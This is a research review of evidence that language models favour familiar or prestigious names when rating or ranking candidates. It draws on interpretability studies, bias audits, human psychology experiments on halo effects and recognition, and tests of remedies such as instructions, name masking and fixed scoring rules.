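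The researchers first sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by what the model could recall. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for components of the model that were active for only one group, and found some that followed this pattern across all four types of entity. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

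Strengthening the "unknown" component made the small Gemma model decline almost every question in a test set, and could make it decline a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" component also reduced later layers' attention to the name, including in the parts of the model that retrieve facts about it. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

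In these models, then, recognition partly controls whether the model can use facts it remembers. If the same is true during ranking, a familiar name may raise a candidate's rank mainly because the model can use what it remembers about that candidate.

Recognizing a name can also lead a model to answer when it has no relevant fact to draw on. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Its signals for a known name were active, although it evidently couldn't recall a correct title.

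Later work found a similar signal in other models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate famous from invented names almost perfectly using the internal states of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Real but obscure people looked much like invented ones, so the signal tracks familiarity rather than existence. The 11-billion-parameter version of Bielik still hardly ever declined to answer questions about invented people. A model can therefore contain a clear familiarity signal with little effect on its behavior. Finding the signal during a ranking task wouldn't prove that it changed any candidate's rank.

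No published study of language models appears to have connected these signals to ranking. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) finds that popular and obscure items are almost perfectly separable inside a recommender system, and tests the effect of steering with that signal. But the system learns from sequences of items that users chose and doesn't read names.

The closest evidence from language models concerns a yes-or-no judgement. *Entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Llama 3.1 8B the facts of an invented disease outbreak and asked whether they justified public health action. The suspected source had either an ordinary name or the name of Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary, who spread typhoid without symptoms. Her name made "yes" more likely, but similar names such as "Mary Mallan" did not.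 Replacing the model's internal state at the last token of "Mallon" with the one from "Mallan" removed the whole effect, but only in the early layers.

The effect seems to have depended on the facts associated with the name as well as its familiarity. For typhoid, the name had more effect when the cook had no symptoms. This matches Mallon's story, though a lack of symptoms would otherwise be weaker grounds for action. The effect was also largest when the laboratory result was positive and smallest when it was negative, so the name did not add a fixed bonus. The post covers one name in one small model, and the forum labelled it "Insufficient Quality", so it is mainly a reason to run a better experiment.

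### Famous and unfavoured

If familiarity alone promoted candidates, every famous name should benefit. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, provide the largest test of this. They wrote thousands of sentences with a blank for a name, such as one in which a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for proof. The right label (here "not credible") is the same whichever country fills the blank. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, and had 16 open models label the results. For each sentence they calculated

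*name effect = (label score with this name − average over all names) / standard deviation over all names*

and then averaged over sentences and tasks. Positive values mean more favourable labels.

| Politician | Name effect | Company | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacinda Ardern | +0.55 | Google | +0.82 |
| Joe Biden | +0.37 | Coca-Cola | +0.64 |
| Silvio Berlusconi | −0.63 | TEPCO | −0.28 |
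| Donald Trump | −0.87 | National Railways of Zimbabwe | −0.38 |

Donald Trump is as famous as anyone on the list and had the lowest score of any politician. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, is much better known than most companies and also scored below average. Reputation explains these results far better than familiarity does.

The direction of the shift also depended on the task. Financial companies scored above average when the task was to rate the quality of a product or service (+0.10) but below average when it was to detect a regulatory violation (−0.14). A bonus for familiarity would have helped them in both tasks.

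Still, the audit doesn't rule out a small familiarity bonus masked by the larger effects of reputation. Elbouanani and colleagues could look for one by comparing names with similar reputations but different numbers of mentions. The scores are also better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. Because they are divided by the standard deviation, Google would get +0.82 even if names hardly ever changed a label, as long as its lead over the other companies was the same relative to that standard deviation.

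An earlier study of company names also found shifts in both directions. In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) had seven models rate about 10,000 passages from Japanese earnings reports on a scale of 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without it. These are the results for four of the models, all of which are now old.

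| Model | Higher with name | Same | Lower with name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 67% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 87% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3% | 81% | 16% |

When given the companies' names, GPT-4o mostly raised its ratings and Claude 3 Haiku mostly lowered them. Both models rated the same companies, so the choice of companies can't explain the contrast. The relationship between rating changes and company size, a rough proxy for fame, also varied by model. The companies whose ratings GPT-4o raised were larger on average than those whose ratings it lowered, whereas for GPT-3.5 they were smaller.

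Some of these changes may have nothing to do with who the companies are. Nakagawa and colleagues report no repeated runs of the same prompt, so it is unknown how much the ratings vary by chance. Adding any name also makes the prompt longer and more specific. Testing an invented company name would have shown how much that alone shifts the ratings.

### An experiment on familiarity alone

The cleanest test would use invented names. Researchers could make up a few hundred hotel names, make some of them familiar to an open model by continuing its training on text that mentions them, and then have the model rank hotels that have these names and identical figures. OLMo would be a good choice because anyone can check that the names are absent from its original training text. Assigning names at random to the groups below would keep quirks of particular names from favouring one group.

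| Added training text | Rank if only familiarity matters | Rank if only facts and reputation matter |
|---|---|---|
| No mentions | No change | No change |
| Many neutral mentions | Rises | No change |
| As many favourable mentions | Rises | Rises |
| As many unfavourable mentions | Rises | Falls |

Varying the number of mentions would show how much exposure it takes to shift a ranking, and varying the gap between the figures would show whether familiarity still matters when they aren't nearly tied. Researchers could use the internal signals that Ferrando and colleagues found to confirm that the neutral names had become familiar.

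No such experiment seems to have been published, but two studies come close. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested for this effect in simulated social media users by repeating some items within the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated items as truer and more important, with the clearer effect on importance. GPT-5-nano's ratings for truth and importance didn't change, and Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated items as slightly truer but lower on other qualities. Repetition during training may not work the same way, because a model can look back at an earlier part of its prompt but not at its training text. If it does, any effect of familiarity will vary a good deal between models.

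*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models, which score possible answers while another model is being trained, on ordinary words rather than names of candidates. When a prompt asked for the best thing, all ten tended to score common words higher than rare ones. This could be because positive words are more common in English, and after the researchers adjusted for that, only two of the ten still showed a significant effect. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, eight of the ten favoured common words even after the adjustment.

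Control names in these tests need to be chosen carefully because names differ in how models split them into tokens. Most LLMs store "Emily" as a single token but may split "Emilee" into two. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) matched such names on frequency, length and demographic associations, and still found systematic differences in how strongly the models' internal states pointed to words like "excellent" or "worried". They don't claim that splitting causes these differences, since a name with its own token may also have appeared more often in training. Invented brands probably split into more tokens than famous ones do, which could in principle explain some of CeraVe's advantage over PureGlow Essence.

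A rise after neutral mentions could also have two explanations. The model may infer quality from fame, or it may simply favor familiar names. The inference could be reasonable, since a hotel that people mention a thousand times is probably large and still in business, which makes the mentions weak evidence of quality. Asking the model for the worst hotel as well as the best would help separate the two explanations. A model that infers quality from fame should choose the familiar hotel less often when asked for the worst, while a model that simply favors familiar names should choose it more often in both cases.

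## Human experiments on halo effects and recognition

Decades before LLMs, psychologists repeatedly showed people meaningless names to test whether familiarity alone changed their judgements. Papers about LLMs often borrow terms from this research and call a preference for a famous name a halo effect or a recognition heuristic. These terms describe different processes, which predict different results for a ranking made from figures.

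### A general impression and its parts

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that army ratings of quite different qualities were suspiciously well correlated. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of the figures from one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, in which intelligence had a correlation of 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Thorndike concluded that judges were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities" (quoted in CiteOriginal).

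Correlations like these can't show how much of the agreement is error, because intelligent cadets may really have been better leaders. Researchers call this real overlap "true halo". Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, note that several studies found more overlap in the true qualities than in the ratings, the reverse of Thorndike's error. A critical review, *Nature and consequences of halo error*, suggests that applied researchers stop using halo indices as outcome measures, partly because nobody had managed to separate true halo from illusory halo. Researchers who study LLMs can avoid this problem by inventing candidates whose features are statistically independent. If each rating should depend on a different column, any correlation between the ratings comes from the model.

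Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested the effect with an experiment instead of correlations. They filmed a Belgian instructor answering the same questions twice, once warmly and once coldly, and showed one version to each of 118 students. On an eight-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version also found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but very few of the second did.

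The instructor might have smiled more when he was being warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. If his visible appearance had caused the whole effect on the ratings of his looks, a group of that size should have produced a t statistic of about 2.5. The actual value was below 1, so appearance probably can't explain the whole effect but might explain part of it. Without sound, the students also couldn't judge whether he softened his accent.

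Nisbett and Wilson distinguish weak and strong halo effects. In a weak halo effect, people use a general impression to guess at attributes they know little about. A strong one changes how they judge attributes they can assess perfectly well. A weak halo might lead a model to assume that a Hilton has clean rooms when the table doesn't mention cleanliness. Only a strong halo would lead it to judge a guest rating of 8.5 in the table as better for a Hilton than for an inn.

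A label given in advance can also produce a halo effect. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who had been led to expect a warm lecturer rated him as more effective, more humorous and less irritable than students who expected a cold one. It made no difference whether the researchers introduced him as a professor of social psychology or of physical education.

### Recognition as a clue to city size

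People can also use their ignorance sensibly by choosing the familiar option. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans correctly said San Diego, compared with all of the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio.

Their recognition heuristic is a rule for such cases. If a person recognises one of two objects and not the other, the person infers that the recognised one has the higher value. How well the rule works depends on its recognition validity:

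*recognition validity = R / (R + W)*

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers the rule would give across all pairs in which the person recognises exactly one object. Someone who recognises 6 of 25 German cities faces 6 × 19 = 114 such pairs. If the recognised city is larger in 91 of them, the validity is 91/114, or about 0.80.

Recognising everything can then be a disadvantage. Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine a test on all pairs of Germany's 100 largest cities. One person recognises 50 of them with a validity of 0.8, and answers 60% of questions correctly when both cities are familiar. Of the pairs, 50.5% contain one recognised city, 24.7% contain none and 24.7% contain two, so the expected score is

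*0.505 × 0.8 + 0.247 × 0.5 + 0.247 × 0.6 = 0.68*

A person who recognises all 100 cities, but knows no more about each, never gets to use the rule and scores only 0.60.

In the main experiment, 22 Chicago students were asked which of two German cities was larger, and on average they picked the recognised one in 90% of the pairs where the rule applied. Goldstein and Gigerenzer then tried to discourage this choice in 21 other students by teaching them that nine of the 30 largest German cities had a top-division football team, and that cities with a team were larger than cities without one in 78% of pairs. In the critical pairs, the student recognised one city, which had no team, and had never heard of the other. The students still chose the recognised city 92% of the time.

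This is the best-known evidence that recognition overrides other information, but the other information was weak. Of the 22 cities whose status the students hadn't learned, five had a team. The chance that the unrecognised city was larger, judged by football alone, was therefore

*(5/22) × 0.78 + (17/22) × 0.5 = 0.56*

Recognition validity for Chicago students was about 0.80. Combining the recognition and football clues as if they were independent gives odds of about three to one in favour of the recognised city, so students who weighed both clues carefully should also have chosen it. The experiment shows that students gave recognition a good deal of weight, but not that they ignored the football clue.

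Later work suggests that many people also use other information. Pohl (2011), in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, points out that people who choose the recognised object may not be relying on recognition, since they usually know something else about it. If they used recognition alone, they would pick the recognised city equally often whether it was right or wrong, but they picked it more often when it was right. Pohl also describes a task in which recognition didn't help participants judge which of two Swiss cities is farther from Interlaken. Some nearly always chose the city they recognised, and others nearly always chose the one they didn't.

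Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, reply to a decade of criticism by specifying when the heuristic applies. Recognition must be a good guide to the answer and must come from ordinary life rather than the laboratory, and people must be working from memory rather than from a table of supplied information. The theory, as stated, therefore does not cover rankings made from a table of figures, even when people make them. The paper also adds a step in which people evaluate whether to use the heuristic.

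### Known brands against star ratings

Shopping experiments more closely resemble the tasks researchers give LLMs. In *The devil you know*, Thoma and Williams (2013) showed 62 people pairs of products such as cameras and laptops, one from a famous brand and one from an obscure brand, each with a star rating. Participants said which product they would be more likely to buy, and the researchers analysed only pairs in which the participant recognised exactly one brand.

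| Stars for the famous brand | Stars for the obscure brand | Famous brand chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 5 | 65% |

People shifted towards the better-rated product, but most choices still went to the famous brand even when it was rated four stars lower. In Chu and Hou's experiments with LLMs, an unknown skincare brand won most trials with a lead of only a tenth of a star. Known names seem to have influenced people's choices far more than the models' choices, with Claude a partial exception.

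The comparison makes the models look slightly better than it should. Participants saw photographs of the products, and the famous ones may have looked better. The instructions also described the stars as a measure of popularity, which a shopper might reasonably ignore. Participants had nothing at stake, so preferring Apple over Kyocera as instructed had no consequences for them.

Hoyer and Brown (1990) had people taste peanut butter and choose between jars. According to Decision Science News' *Recognition can be stronger than perception*, 75% of participants chose the jar with a recognised brand when all three jars contained the same peanut butter. When the researchers put better peanut butter in a jar with an unknown label, only 20% chose it, and 73% preferred the recognised brand. It is hard to say whether the people who preferred the recognised brand ignored the taste or could barely detect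 the difference.

### Liking what has been seen before

Mere exposure concerns liking, whereas the recognition heuristic concerns inferences about facts such as population. Zajonc (1965) proposed in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, a technical report that preceded his 1968 article, that repeatedly encountering something is enough to make a person like it more. In the experiments summarised in Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, participants saw nonsense words, unfamiliar written characters and photographs of men's faces between 0 and 25 times each. Zajonc also reported that words with pleasant meanings tend to be more common, but that is weaker evidence because people may talk more about things they like.

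Repeated exposure doesn't always increase liking, and liking often falls again after many repetitions. The Psychologist reports an experiment in which younger and older adults saw 24 faces a varying number of times and then rated those and 24 new ones. The researchers followed procedures that had produced the effect before, but found substantial evidence against an effect of repetition.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer ran an experiment with city names that resembles adding neutral mentions to a model's training text. Sixteen residents of Munich came to the laboratory once a week for four weeks and repeatedly saw the names of American cities, with no information about how large the cities were. In the last session, they were asked which of two cities was larger. When they had seen one name only in the experiment and the other was new to them, they chose the repeated name 74% of the time. Exposure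 to a name without any facts about the city can therefore change judgments of its size, at least in people.

### Famous authors and human reviewers

The sociologist Robert Merton (1968) coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of eminent scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says whoever has will be given more. The term describes a pattern of rewards rather than a mental process. Halo effects could produce this pattern, and so could readers who sensibly expect more from researchers with a good record.

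Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) measured the effect of author fame on peer review at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference. Each of 500 submissions went to four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names. When reviewers could see the names, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by about 1.6, after an adjustment for the paper's quality. For a paper with an even chance of a favourable review, that raises the probability to about 62%. The adjustment used the scores of the two reviewers who couldn't see the names, which are a noisy measure of quality. If famous authors also write better papers, the estimated effect of fame includes some of that difference in quality.

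Huber and colleagues (2022) tested how an author's prominence affects reviews of the same paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written the paper with an early-career research associate, so the team could truthfully show reviewers either author's name. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the associate's.

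The laureate's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points, and the associate's raised it by 17. By contrast, random names made no detectable difference to GPT-4o mini's ratings in the study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues. The human experiment used only one paper and one author of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of fame from that of anything else the two names suggest, such as age or origin. The reviewers also had the entire paper in front of them, so a name can bias judgments even when the evidence is available.

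### What each account predicts for a ranking

Suppose an LLM ranks hotels from a table and puts the Hilton first. Each of the following accounts could explain this ranking, but they predict different further results.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | The model also gives the Hilton better ratings for separate attributes | The name changes the Hilton's rank but none of those ratings |
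| Strict recognition heuristic | A recognised hotel beats an unrecognised one, whatever the figures | A large enough lead reverses the choice |
| Mere exposure | A familiar name rises even if the model has no facts about the hotel | Many neutral mentions change nothing |
| Use of prior knowledge | The name matters less as the figures become more reliable | The effect stays the same size with much better data |

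The strict recognition heuristic fits the evidence worst, because the real brand in Chu and Hou's trials almost always lost to an invented one with better specifications. The heuristic also applies only when one candidate is unrecognised. It could apply to CeraVe and PureGlow Essence, but it can't explain a model's preference between two well-known genes or two well-known chains.

Nobody seems to have tested the mere-exposure effect in LLMs by adding neutral mentions of a name to their training text. Exposure can't be the only influence, though, because some very famous politicians receive low scores.

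The results on prior knowledge are mixed. The LLMs that Ma and colleagues tested relied less on variable names as they saw more contradictory examples. But in the study by Zhao and colleagues, an eminent author's advantage stopped shrinking once the models had read a paper's introduction. Neither study used a table of candidates.

### Hobbies and portraits as a test for halo effects

The most direct test of the halo prediction on models used irrelevant information instead of names. In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and other models of its generation résumés of low or medium quality for three jobs at an invented technology company. They removed personal identifiers and made up all the universities and employers so that prestige couldn't affect the ratings. Each model rated the applicant on ten questions, first from the résumé alone and then with the irrelevant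 information added, such as a description of a hobby or a social media picture.

Hobbies had little effect on most models. GPT-4o's total over the ten ratings never moved by more than one point, but the small Llama 3.1 8B subtracted 4.7 points for baking. Pictures had more effect. An office background added 1.9 points to GPT-4o's total and a cooking scene subtracted 0.2, a difference of about a fifth of a point per rating.

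Every kind of picture raised the total for LLaVA-OneVision 72B, by 3.5 to 5.7 points, but most of the rise came with any picture at all, even one of snowboarding. The baseline had no picture, and all the faces were good-looking by design, so the rise could be a halo effect from attractiveness or just a response to the presence of an image. The study lacked a control to separate the two, much as some of the authorship studies lacked an unknown name.

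Kim and colleagues also use an unusual definition of a halo effect. They counted one only if the added material changed the score, the model's written reasons drifted away from the résumé, and that drift statistically accounted for the whole change. By this rule, a studio portrait that raised GPT-4o's total by 1.7 points produced a halo effect, but the same kind of portrait did not when it raised GPT-4o-mini's total by 2.6 points. The sizes of the score changes are therefore more informative than the number of halo effects.

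The breakdown by type of question is the part that bears most on rankings. With hobbies added, ratings of education moved less than ratings of experience and communication, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because a résumé states an applicant's education clearly. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no halo on education with pictures either. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's weak form, in which an impression fills in what the evidence leaves open. If famous names work the same way, they should affect a model's guess about a hotel's service more than its reading of a printed guest rating. (LLaVA-OneVision 72B is an exception, since pictures raised its education ratings too.)

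No published study seems to have tested this with names and a table. Researchers could easily do so by showing a model the same row under "Hilton" and under an invented name, and asking it to rate the price, location and guest score one at a time before asking for a ranking.

### Similar choices with different causes

People and LLMs behave fairly similarly when options are nearly tied. Both tend to pick the known brand when the products are otherwise equal, and both rate a paper more highly under an eminent name. Their behaviour is less similar when the evidence favours another brand. In that case, the people in Thoma and Williams's experiment stayed with the famous brand far more often than most of the models did.

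Similar choices are poor evidence of a similar cause, even among people. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* (2014) sets out what different decision rules predict for Thoma and Williams's three conditions. A shopper who follows the recognition heuristic picks the famous brand every time, but so does a shopper who adds up all the information and gives recognition more weight than the star ratings. The choices alone therefore don't show whether the shopper looked at the ratings.

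An LLM could also favour famous names for a reason that doesn't apply in the same way to people. Its training text contains many reviews, rankings and recommendations by people who already favoured those names. The model could learn to reproduce their conclusions without forming a general impression of its own that colours its other judgements. Its output would still resemble a halo effect, because human halo effects influenced the text it learned from.

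Asking people or LLMs to explain their judgments doesn't establish what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson asked some of their students whether liking the instructor had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent, and most said that it hadn't. Others, asked the opposite question after seeing the cold version, said that those features had made them like him less. In fact, their dislike of him had lowered their ratings of the features, and most of the students still denied any such influence in interviews afterwards. An LLM's account of why it ranked the Hilton first deserves at least as much suspicion.

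## Trials of remedies: instructions, masking and fixed scoring rules

Users can try to get a ranking based only on the figures by telling the model to ignore the names, removing the names from the prompt, or ranking the items with a fixed formula. Researchers have tried all three, though mostly on tasks where the model assigns a label or makes a single choice rather than ranking items from a table.

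### Telling the model to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues ran their paper-recommendation test with three prompts. The plain prompt asked for the paper that best addressed the query. A mild version told the model to judge only technical contribution, methodology and relevance, and not to consider author fame, institutional prestige, h-indices or citation counts. A strong version, headed "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION", also told it to ignore publication venues and judge solely by the abstract.

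| Instruction | Recommendations that changed after a credential swap | Explanations that mentioned prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction prevented about 13 changes in every 100 recommendations. How large an improvement that is depends on the noise floor, which the researchers didn't measure. When they inflated the credentials of middling papers instead of swapping them, almost as many recommendations changed under the strong prompt (21.0%) as under the plain one (21.8%). They conclude that instructions reduce the effect of swapped credentials but not of inflated ones. However, most of the changes after inflation may have been noise, which no such instruction would remove. If the noise floor was around 21%, the strong instruction cut the excess from about 23 percentage points to about 10, or by more than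 half. If there was no noise, it cut the changes by only 29%.

The mild instruction reduced the changes in four of the five small open models, by as much as 12.4 points for Gemma 2 9B, but increased them in three frontier models: gpt-5.4 (from 21.2% to 26.0%), gemini-3-flash-preview (27.6% to 32.0%) and claude-sonnet-4-6 (26.4% to 28.8%). The average increase across these three models, 3.9 points, is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but none of the individual increases is.

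One possible reason is that the mild prompt didn't mention venues, the strongest signal in the pilot experiment. A model that followed the prompt literally could have relied more on the venue. This is a guess, and the strong prompt differed in tone as well as content. Adding only venues to the mild prompt's list would help test this explanation.

Under the strong instruction, mentions of prestige dropped by about three quarters, while the changes prestige caused dropped by less than a third. The prompts partly explain this gap, because the mild and strong versions also included a sentence instructing the model to justify its choice by technical merit or research content alone. A model could comply with that sentence just by leaving prestige out of its explanation. The count of mentions is also rough, since it came from a keyword search that included words such as "recent" and "impactful".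 Still, anyone who checked only the explanations would have concluded that the strong instruction had nearly solved the problem, so explanations are a poor way to audit a ranking.

### Vague instructions and specific ones

Khan and colleagues tried a vaguer instruction in their test with real news articles, telling the models not to favour any particular source. This had little effect and sometimes increased the models' preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

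Instructions worked better when they named a factor to prioritise. In another of the study's experiments, models chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. An instruction to prioritise delivery time raised its choice of the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%. Khan and colleagues argue that getting a model to prioritise a factor is different from getting it to disregard an existing preference. The sellers were also mostly unknown, so the model had few reputations to ignore. Even so, when told to prioritise price, it missed the cheapest offer 30% of the time, an error that sorting the offers by price would avoid.

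The most effective instruction was Wang and Song's reminder that the person in the text might share a name with a well-known figure but was not that figure. It also told the model to label only what the text said. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Luna stopped filling gaps in a text with the celebrity's remembered occupation, age or country. On thin notes about job applicants, the shift towards the celebrity's occupation also fell from 4.4 points to zero. The published results don't include leadership ratings under the reminder, so it is unclear whether it removes the bonus that a famous name gave those applicants.

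The reminder also lowered GPT's accuracy in labelling a person's gender when the text indicated it, from 85.9% to 77.7%. The model declined to answer more often, but that explains only part of the drop. The reminder also seems to have made the model give less weight to some of the information about the person in the text.

Differences between the studies could explain why this instruction succeeded where others failed. The reminder supplied a fact that made the celebrity's biography irrelevant. A similar reminder would be false for KRAS, which really is the well-known gene, or for a paper that really was published in a leading journal. Wang and Song also let the models answer "cannot determine", whereas a model that has to recommend one paper needs some basis for choosing between similar candidates.

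The measures also have different lowest possible values. GPT never gave the remembered labels for synthetic names, so an effect of zero was attainable. But the share of recommendations that change can't fall below the noise floor, however well an instruction works. The evidence that the reminder works comes from only one model, because Claude and Gemini had no unsupported labels to remove. Testing all these instructions on the same models with the same ranking task would show how much the wording matters.

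### Taking the names out

Wang and Song also tested masking by replacing each person's name with a placeholder. The effect of celebrity necessarily disappeared, because the celebrity's text and the substitute's text are identical without the names. More informatively, masking did not make the other labels less accurate. Accuracy on occupation, age and country stayed at 99% or above where the text supplied them. Accuracy on gender rose to 100% for all three models, because the texts indicated gender through pronouns and the names had been a distraction.

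They then used masking to check unmasked answers. They gave the model each text twice, with and without the name, and treated any disagreement as a warning. This flagged 12.5% of GPT's labels, 6.3% of Claude's and 1.6% of Gemini's. It wrongly flagged at most 1% of the labels that the text supported. Using the masked answer whenever the two disagreed raised GPT's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%, but took twice as many requests. Using this check on a ranking would require several runs of each version to allow for noise.

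Masking is harder when a candidate comes with a long text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, tested two methods on transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with investors. The simple method replaced names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders, but GPT-4o-mini still named the company in 66.88% of the transcripts. The stronger method had GPT-4o-mini mask the text and then try to identify the company and date. If it succeeded, it paraphrased the text and tried again, for up to three rounds. This reduced correct identifications to 9.04%.

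Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, show how a company can remain recognisable without its name. They removed the names of the company and its executives from the opening of a 2015 earnings call by the chipmaker AMD, but the text still mentioned a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. None of these details is enough alone, but together they let many LLMs identify AMD.

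Their remedy is to swap such details between similar passages from different companies' calls. For example, AMD's event might move to Texas in late March. The user sets a limit on the risk of identification and then chooses the swaps that distort the text least. In a test on 35 calls, this made it significantly harder for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the companies. However, the distortion measure captures only how typical the altered text looks, not whether a model would still draw the right conclusions from it. The method is also unsuitable for the figures in a ranking table, because giving one gene another gene's mutation frequency would falsify the evidence.

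### What masking loses

To measure the loss from masking, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade each company within a year. The main test used 2,488 calls held after the model's training cutoff. The table shows how much the actual risk of a downgrade rose with each standard-deviation increase in the model's score.

| Transcript given to the model | Rise in downgrade risk |
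|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 points |
| Simple masking | 4.7 points |
| Stronger masking | 4.9 points |
| Simple masking, with numbers and dates left in | 5.8 points |
| Simple masking, with people and organisations left in | 5.8 points |

Both methods lost useful information. The stronger one hid the identities of far more companies but lost no more information, so hiding identities can't explain all of the loss. Leaving in the numbers and dates recovered most of the lost information, even with the names hidden. That is encouraging for ranking from a table, where the figures normally remain visible, although a table is very different from a 9,500-token transcript.

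Names were useful too, since leaving them in recovered just as much. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company announcing 10,000 layoffs, which may signal distress at a failing retailer but cost discipline at a profitable technology company. After masking, the two announcements read the same. The researchers estimate that about 59% of the lost predictive power came from the model judging the same passage differently, and the rest from its relying on different passages. The model also tended to rate the masked transcripts as riskier than the originals.

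They propose a measure of this loss that doesn't require knowing the outcomes. It uses standardised scores for the original and masked versions and the correlation between them:

*anonymization gap = |masked score / correlation − original score|*

If the correlation is 0.9, a company with a masked score of 1.8 and an original score of 1.0 has a gap of 1.0. The masked scores predicted downgrades less well for calls with larger gaps. But the gap, like promotion, measures only disagreement. Wu and colleagues had evidence from after the training cutoff that the original scores were better. Without such evidence, a large gap could mean either that the mask hid something useful or that the name misled the model.

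### Names that are partly data

Some names contain information that a ranking ought to use. Generic drug names end in a stem that indicates the drug's class, such as "-mab" for monoclonal antibodies or "-rasib" for the KRAS inhibitors sotorasib and adagrasib. Replacing sotorasib with Drug_017 hides its class, which the analyst can restore by adding a column for drug class. If only one drug in the table belongs to a class, though, that column may identify it, so the analyst has to either omit the class or risk unmasking the drug.

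The analyst faces the same choice with figures that reveal a name. A bin labelled "30% or more" would hide the mutation frequency that identifies KRAS, but it would also hide KRAS's lead over a gene at 31%. Normalising a share's figures within its sector shows how it compares with similar companies but hides whether the whole sector is cheap. The analyst must make the same changes in the named prompt, so that only the names differ.

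Cuccarese's protocol lets the analyst mask some columns and leave others unmasked. Disease names are a borderline case because they evoke outside knowledge but also specify what the model is ranking the genes for.

### Letting a fixed program decide

Instead of hiding names, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, took the final decision away from the model. In their framework, ICE-Guard, the model reads a case and fills in a short form, and a fixed program turns the form into a decision. For a loan application, the program awards points as follows:

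| Feature extracted by the model | Points |
|---|---|
| Good credit | 2 |
| Stable employment | 1 |
| Low debt relative to income | 1 |

The program approves any application with at least two points. An applicant with fair credit, a stable job and low debt gets exactly two. The applicant's name can't affect how the program adds the points, but it can affect what the model writes on the form. If a name makes the model call the job unstable, the score drops to one and the program refuses the loan. The program applies its rule consistently, but the rule may still be a poor one, since it approves everyone with good credit, however large their debts.

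Basu and Chakraborty first let 11 LLMs decide freely on cases from ten fields, including lending, hiring and finance. They estimated a noise floor of about 5% from 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. On average, demographic swaps changed 2.2% of decisions, which is below that floor, and authority swaps changed 5.8%, which is barely above it. In finance, however, authority swaps changed 22.6% of decisions.

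These authority swaps often changed a source's credentials rather than the candidate's name. In one finance case, both versions described Silverline Analytics with the same revenue and growth, but the recommendation to buy its shares came from a top JP Morgan analyst in one and a retail investor's blog in the other. A sensible investor might trust the analyst more. The demographic swaps did change people's names, but from one ordinary name to another. ICE-Guard's flip rates therefore do not measure how much a well-known name raises a candidate's ranking, though its remedy could apply to famous names too.

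Nine models then used the fixed rules. The table shows the share of decisions that changed across all types of swap.

| Model | Deciding freely | With fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
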